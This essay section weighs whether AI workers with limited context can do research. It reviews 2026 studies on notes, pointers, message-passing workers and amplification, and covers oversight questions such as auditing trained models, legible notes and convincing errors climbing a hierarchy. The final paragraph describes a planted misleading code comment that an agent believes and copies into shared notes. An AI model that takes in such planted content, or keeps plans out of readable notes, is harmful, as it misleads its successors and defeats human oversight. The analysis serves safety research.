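*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case for using notes and pointers together. The researchers gave models tasks that normally build up a long history, such as repairing programs, searching Wikipedia and handling requests from simulated customers. Usually, the model sees its whole history at every step. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the model writes notes when its history reaches a set length, and a fresh conversation continues from the original task and the notes. In the strictest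 version, each copy of the model takes a single action, such as opening a file, then updates the notes and stops.

The main models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

| Task | Model | Whole history | Notes, at most 16,000 tokens in view | One action per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair real programs (500 tasks) | Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
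| | GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 84.6 | 82.4 |
| Command-line jobs (89 tasks) | Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| | GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (824 questions) | Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.6 | – |
| | GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 87.1 | – |

Belcak and colleagues tried 22 combinations of task and length limit, with limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Opus scored from 3.7 points below to 5.6 points above its whole-history score, and GPT from 3.3 below to 4.4 above. The repair tasks closely resemble fixing the shop's bug. If each copy took one action, one would search for uses of the ten lines, another would read the tax file and note "expects cents", and a later one would change the display.

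Ordinary summaries made poor notes because models tend to give every fact equal weight and to stress whatever the record repeats. The best notes were good briefs. They repeated the original task almost word for word, stated what the agent was doing and meant to do next, and listed the plan, the conditions for finishing and anything the remaining work required.

The researchers also tested seven sets of questions about long texts. They stored each text in files, which the agent searched and read in short passages. On 100 questions that each draw on several real documents, Opus scored 84% when its view was limited to 16,000 tokens and 65% when it received all the documents at once. GPT scored 83% and 82% in the same two conditions. The comparison favours the searching agent because it could work through many steps. On another set, about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, Opus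 wrote roughly 20 times as many tokens when it searched as when it read everything at once.

Short views are cheaper to serve, but they do not always save customers money. A model needs more computing time for each new token when it has more text in view. On three open-weights models, serving a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per token as serving one of 16,000. Belcak and colleagues assumed a similar ratio for Claude and GPT and estimated that short views make the long jobs 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but no customer could get those prices. At published prices, using a 16,000-token view for the 500 repairs lowered the bill for Opus from $420 to $313 but raised the bill for GPT from $168 to $203. GPT cost more with short views in 21 of the 22 settings.

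Restricting how much the models could see at once hurt most on the Wikipedia questions, where both models lost accuracy at every limit. Five open-weights models also tried the program repairs, and all five did worse than usual with a 16,000-token limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long outputs left little room for progress between one set of notes and the next. Ought's players had the same problem when reading took their whole turn.

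Two features of the study limit how much it shows about research. First, many of the jobs were not very long. Half of GPT's repairs took no more than 18,000 tokens with the whole history in view, so at the 48,000 limit at least half of them finished without any notes. GPT's largest gain came at that limit, and part of it is probably due to chance. Second, the "short" views were short only by the standards of current models. Sixteen thousand tokens is about 12,000 words, and even the copies that took one action typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. The judges in Ought's music-review game could read 650 characters. Belcak and colleagues don't claim that every task can be done without a long view.

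### Evidence that short views cost something

Belcak and colleagues note that an agent logging every coin toss in notes of fixed length must eventually lose some of the results. They answer that the system can keep a full record for the agent to search, so the agent needs pointers as well as notes. That helps only if the agent realises it has forgotten something, and *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) puts the answer in doubt. In its tests, agents used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which they could look up again anything they had already seen. The pass rate still fell as the view got smaller, and it fell much more sharply on longer tasks.

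*CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs in which an agent succeeded, replaces the history with notes partway through, and has the same agent finish the job. Replacing the history later made results worse in search tasks but better in programming. This is probably because a programmer's progress is saved in the files, where the next worker finds it regardless of the notes, while the progress of a search exists only in the history. That would also explain the losses on the Wikipedia questions. When notes lost information or progress, agents often repeated work until their budget ran out.

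Research has much in common with the search tasks. An experiment leaves data behind, but a suspicion about a reagent or the reason for abandoning an approach is lost unless somebody writes it down.

*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own compaction method, reports that the method raised the success rate on long program repairs by 12 points without using more tokens. According to the report, compaction helps only if the agent works long enough to need it, the notes are written early enough, and there is time for the gain to appear.

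### Workers who stay to answer questions

In HCH, and in the recursive models that Yang and colleagues analysed, a copy's work is lost once it has answered. Suppose a copy reads the tax file and reports that the calculation is correct. If someone later asks whether the calculation takes amounts in cents, a new copy has to read the file from the beginning.

In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the workers keep running instead. A model can start new workers, send a message to any of them, wait for messages and stop. Each worker keeps its own history, so the one that has read the tax file can answer "in cents" at once. The worker on the display can ask it without going through a coordinator.

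Workers that message each other directly can each hold less in context than a coordinator would, and the saving depends on how many others each one needs to hear from. Suppose a job takes T rounds and has N workers, each of which needs messages of up to M tokens from k others in every round. A coordinator that collects all the messages and starts new workers each round ends up with about T × N × M tokens in its context. If the workers stay and write to each other directly, each needs only about T × k × M, provided its own reasoning grows no faster than the messages it receives. In a Sudoku with 25 rows and 25 columns, each of the 625 cells shares a row, column or block with 64 others. With one worker per cell, each worker needs about a tenth as many tokens as the coordinator. If each worker needs messages from nearly all the others, k is close to N and the saving disappears.

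Liu and colleagues trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on such Sudokus, using only puzzles that a solver can finish by repeatedly filling in cells that have only one possible value left.

| Arrangement | 9 × 9 puzzles solved | 25 × 25 puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who stay and send messages | 100% | 72% |
| New workers each round, with a coordinator | 93% | too large to train |
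| GPT-5 Pro without tools or special training | 100% | 20% |

GPT-5 Pro solved four of the 20 puzzles (20%), and the researchers don't present this as a direct comparison. A program with the method built in wrote the training examples, so these workers did not have to figure out whom to ask.

One test compared persistent workers with one-shot recursive calls on 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each persistent worker kept one chunk of the text and sent a summary to a parent, which could question any worker again. One-shot workers had tools for searching and writing code but were discarded after answering. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, persistent workers got 37.8% right and took 61 seconds per question, compared with 29.7% and 106 seconds for one-shot workers. With the stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.5% and 46.7%, and persistent workers took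 less than half the time.

With the stronger model, persistent workers got 28.0% right on questions about collections of program code, such as the shop's, while one-shot workers got 52.0%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap, but a worker who can search the code will find every use of the ten lines, while a parent who reads summaries may not know that the tax file matters. They do say that in open-ended tasks, knowing whom to ask and when may take careful instructions or more training.

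### Making "what matters here?" a question for workers

None of this helps a worker who never wonders about tax. According to the mildest form of premise 3, nobody can find a good way to split the problem without first understanding it. Christiano's reply is to have workers find the split. In his scheme, called meta-execution, copies answer questions of the form "what should happen next?", and no copy has to decide directly how to repair the price. Their messages contain text with pointers to other messages or other copies.

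The copy at the top might receive only pointers to the complaint and the ten lines of code, and answer that somebody should list what the complaint could mean. Another copy lists a wrong price in the database, a right price in the wrong unit, and a wrong currency. A third is asked what one should know before changing a line of code, and answers from its general training that one should know what else uses it. None of these questions mentions tax, and a worker who knows nothing about the shop can answer them all. General questions can thus let workers reach by routine steps what would otherwise take an insight.

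Wentworth doubts that this goes far enough. If the person at the top asks copies which questions to ask, and those copies ask their own copies, the chain must end with a worker who has only what it knew before the job began. He sees no reason why that worker's list of questions should be complete. Its prior knowledge should be enough for most bugs, because most bugs resemble earlier ones. In a new field, the decisive question may not be on anyone's list. In the example of the falling stone, nobody had a reason to ask whether finding a speed and finding a slope were the same operation.

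The scheme also takes a lot of work. One exchange about it used the phrase "something you design for the present", where "the present" could mean a gift or the current moment. Writing out just one of these readings took several nested pointers. Christiano thought the scheme would work because he had played this kind of game himself and found it very hard to get stuck, but that is much weaker evidence than a test. Donovan, a commenter, asked whether starting from "what should happen next?" mainly makes the system harder to trick, while its ability comes from the tree itself. If so, a tree that starts from the specific question would be about as capable, and meta-execution is a weaker reply to premise 3 than it looks.

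### Many teams and one question

A reader who debated HCH with Wentworth proposed that the person at the top first send a hard question whole to many teams that try different approaches, while other teams summarise and criticise their work. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching mistakes. Workers could pass along pointers to the original question and ask about anything ambiguous.

In the shop, some teams will divide by 100 in the shared lines because it is the obvious repair, and a vote might well choose it. A critic can reject that repair without a majority by placing a test order and showing that the receipt has a tax of 4 cents instead of 4 euros. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of finding the right repair and the critics always recognise it. If the teams fail independently, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Copies of one model often don't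 fail independently, as the checkers puzzle showed.

**The misstated question.** All the teams work from the same written request. Suppose a shop's manager writes "the price is displayed wrongly, please fix it". If she thought about it, she would want to know whether the customers who ordered last week paid the right amount. Any number of teams could fix the display perfectly without checking those orders. Wentworth thinks that a question put into English already differs from what the asker has in mind, and that delegation cannot correct the difference because only the asker knows what she meant.

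A critic could ask her whether past orders matter too. The reader was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would think of whatever safeguards it needed in a couple of weeks. Wentworth thought this was roughly where they disagreed. He answered that she can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it has asked everything it should unless she already knows the right questions.

Wentworth's objection applies to full-context reasoners as well as bounded workers, since both can misunderstand the manager's sentence. But a full-context reasoner could have worked with her for months and learned what she usually leaves out. Wentworth makes an exception for a simulation of the asker thinking for a very long time, since she has nobody else to misinform. He adds that people have no better check on their own reasoning either.

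Convincing errors, like urgent messages, are more likely than others to be passed up at each level of a tree. Suppose the lowest workers produce 100 ordinary errors and one very convincing one, and readers at each level pass on an ordinary error 10% of the time and the convincing one 90% of the time. After three levels, an average of 0.1 ordinary errors (100 × 0.1³) and 0.73 convincing ones (0.9³) remain. An error at the top is therefore about seven times as likely to be the convincing one as an ordinary one, even though ordinary errors were a hundred times as common at the bottom.

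A test breaks the pattern. If a worker eloquently but wrongly blames the tax calculation, a test order refutes the explanation in a minute. Another reader therefore suggested giving the people in HCH a laboratory. Wentworth was much more optimistic about a system with access to experiments, but warned that people tend to unintentionally avoid tests they expect to fail and to blame bad results on someone else's part of the work. He also expected copies of himself to watch for persuasive errors, though he was not confident. He suspected that most people wrongly believe their own copies would do well.

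The equivalent of a test order for a choice of research question may take years, and until then the teams have only each other's arguments to go on. As Wentworth remarked about experts, someone who can't tell real expertise from a prestigious fake probably can't identify judges who can.

### Training the skill into one model

The last reply is iterated amplification, in which the next model learns to give the group's answers directly. After training on thousands of bugs, it would read the ten lines and advise changing the display and checking who else uses the price. One commenter suggested that the new model should answer familiar questions itself and call on a group only for unfamiliar ones. This would also produce training examples where they would help the model most.

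The trained model is harder to inspect than the group, though. People could read the group's messages and see which worker had found out about cents. The trained model gives them a repair, perhaps with an explanation it wrote. The skill is now in the model's weights, so reading the messages no longer helps.

People can audit such a model by having the group redo a sample of the model's answers from scratch. If one answer in 100 contains a particular fault, 300 audits have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one case. This works for faults the group recognises. Once the model is better than the group, a disagreement no longer shows which of them is wrong.

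Training can also keep the steps small. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to read a written state, take one action and rewrite the state for the next copy. *RECAP* (2026) and *CompactionRL* already train models to write better notes for their successors. This is difficult, according to *RECAP*, because the effect of one set of notes depends on many later actions and perhaps on further rounds of notes. Models trained this way leave a written record, but if the training rewards only finished tasks, it doesn't encourage them to write notes that people can understand.

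### How bounded is a worker that can open, remember and ask?

Each reply gives the worker more access to the wider context, and critics can turn this into a dilemma. A worker that keeps strictly to its ten lines breaks the tax calculation, but one that may open any of the 2,000 files, read everyone's notes and question its colleagues without limit is close to being a full-context reasoner with a poor memory. If such workers can do research, premise 3 is false, but much of the reason for wanting bounded workers is also lost.

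| Reply | What the worker gains | What remains of its isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers | Access to the whole program | People can see which files it opened, and it forgets them afterwards |
| Shared notes | A memory outside itself | People can read all of that memory |
| Workers who stay | A history of its own, and contacts | People can read the messages, but the histories grow with every round |
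| Asking what matters | Very little | Almost all of it, spread over far more messages |
| Many teams | Criticism | Each team can stay cut off until it hands in its answer |
| Training | The group's skill | None of it once the model handles the whole problem alone |

Meta-execution isolates workers the most but has the least evidence that it works. Notes and pointers give up some of that isolation and have the most evidence, at least on jobs that take a model hours rather than months.

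A system can isolate its workers in some ways and not in others, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. In Belcak's strictest arrangement, every copy could open any file but passed only the notes to its successor. This arrangement completed about as many repairs as an agent that could see its whole history. On this kind of work, at least, taking away private memory does little harm, while the shop's bug shows that restricting what a worker may open can do a lot of harm.

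Taking away private memory has some safety value, because a plan that lasts longer than one action has to appear in the notes. If each copy writes 1,000 words, a job of 200 actions produces 200,000 words of notes, which is longer than *Great Expectations*. Most of each copy's notes repeat the previous copy's, so a program could show a human reader only the changes. The notes also include the agent's intentions and next steps, because Belcak and colleagues found that this helps. The chain as a whole therefore follows a lasting plan, much as a single agent would, but the plan is written down.

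Letting workers open any file also exposes them to misleading content. Suppose a careless or malicious programmer left a comment in one of the 2,000 files saying that prices are always in euros and nobody needs to check the tax. A worker restricted to ten lines would never see the comment, but a worker with pointers may believe it and write it into the notes, and every later copy would then start from the same mistake.
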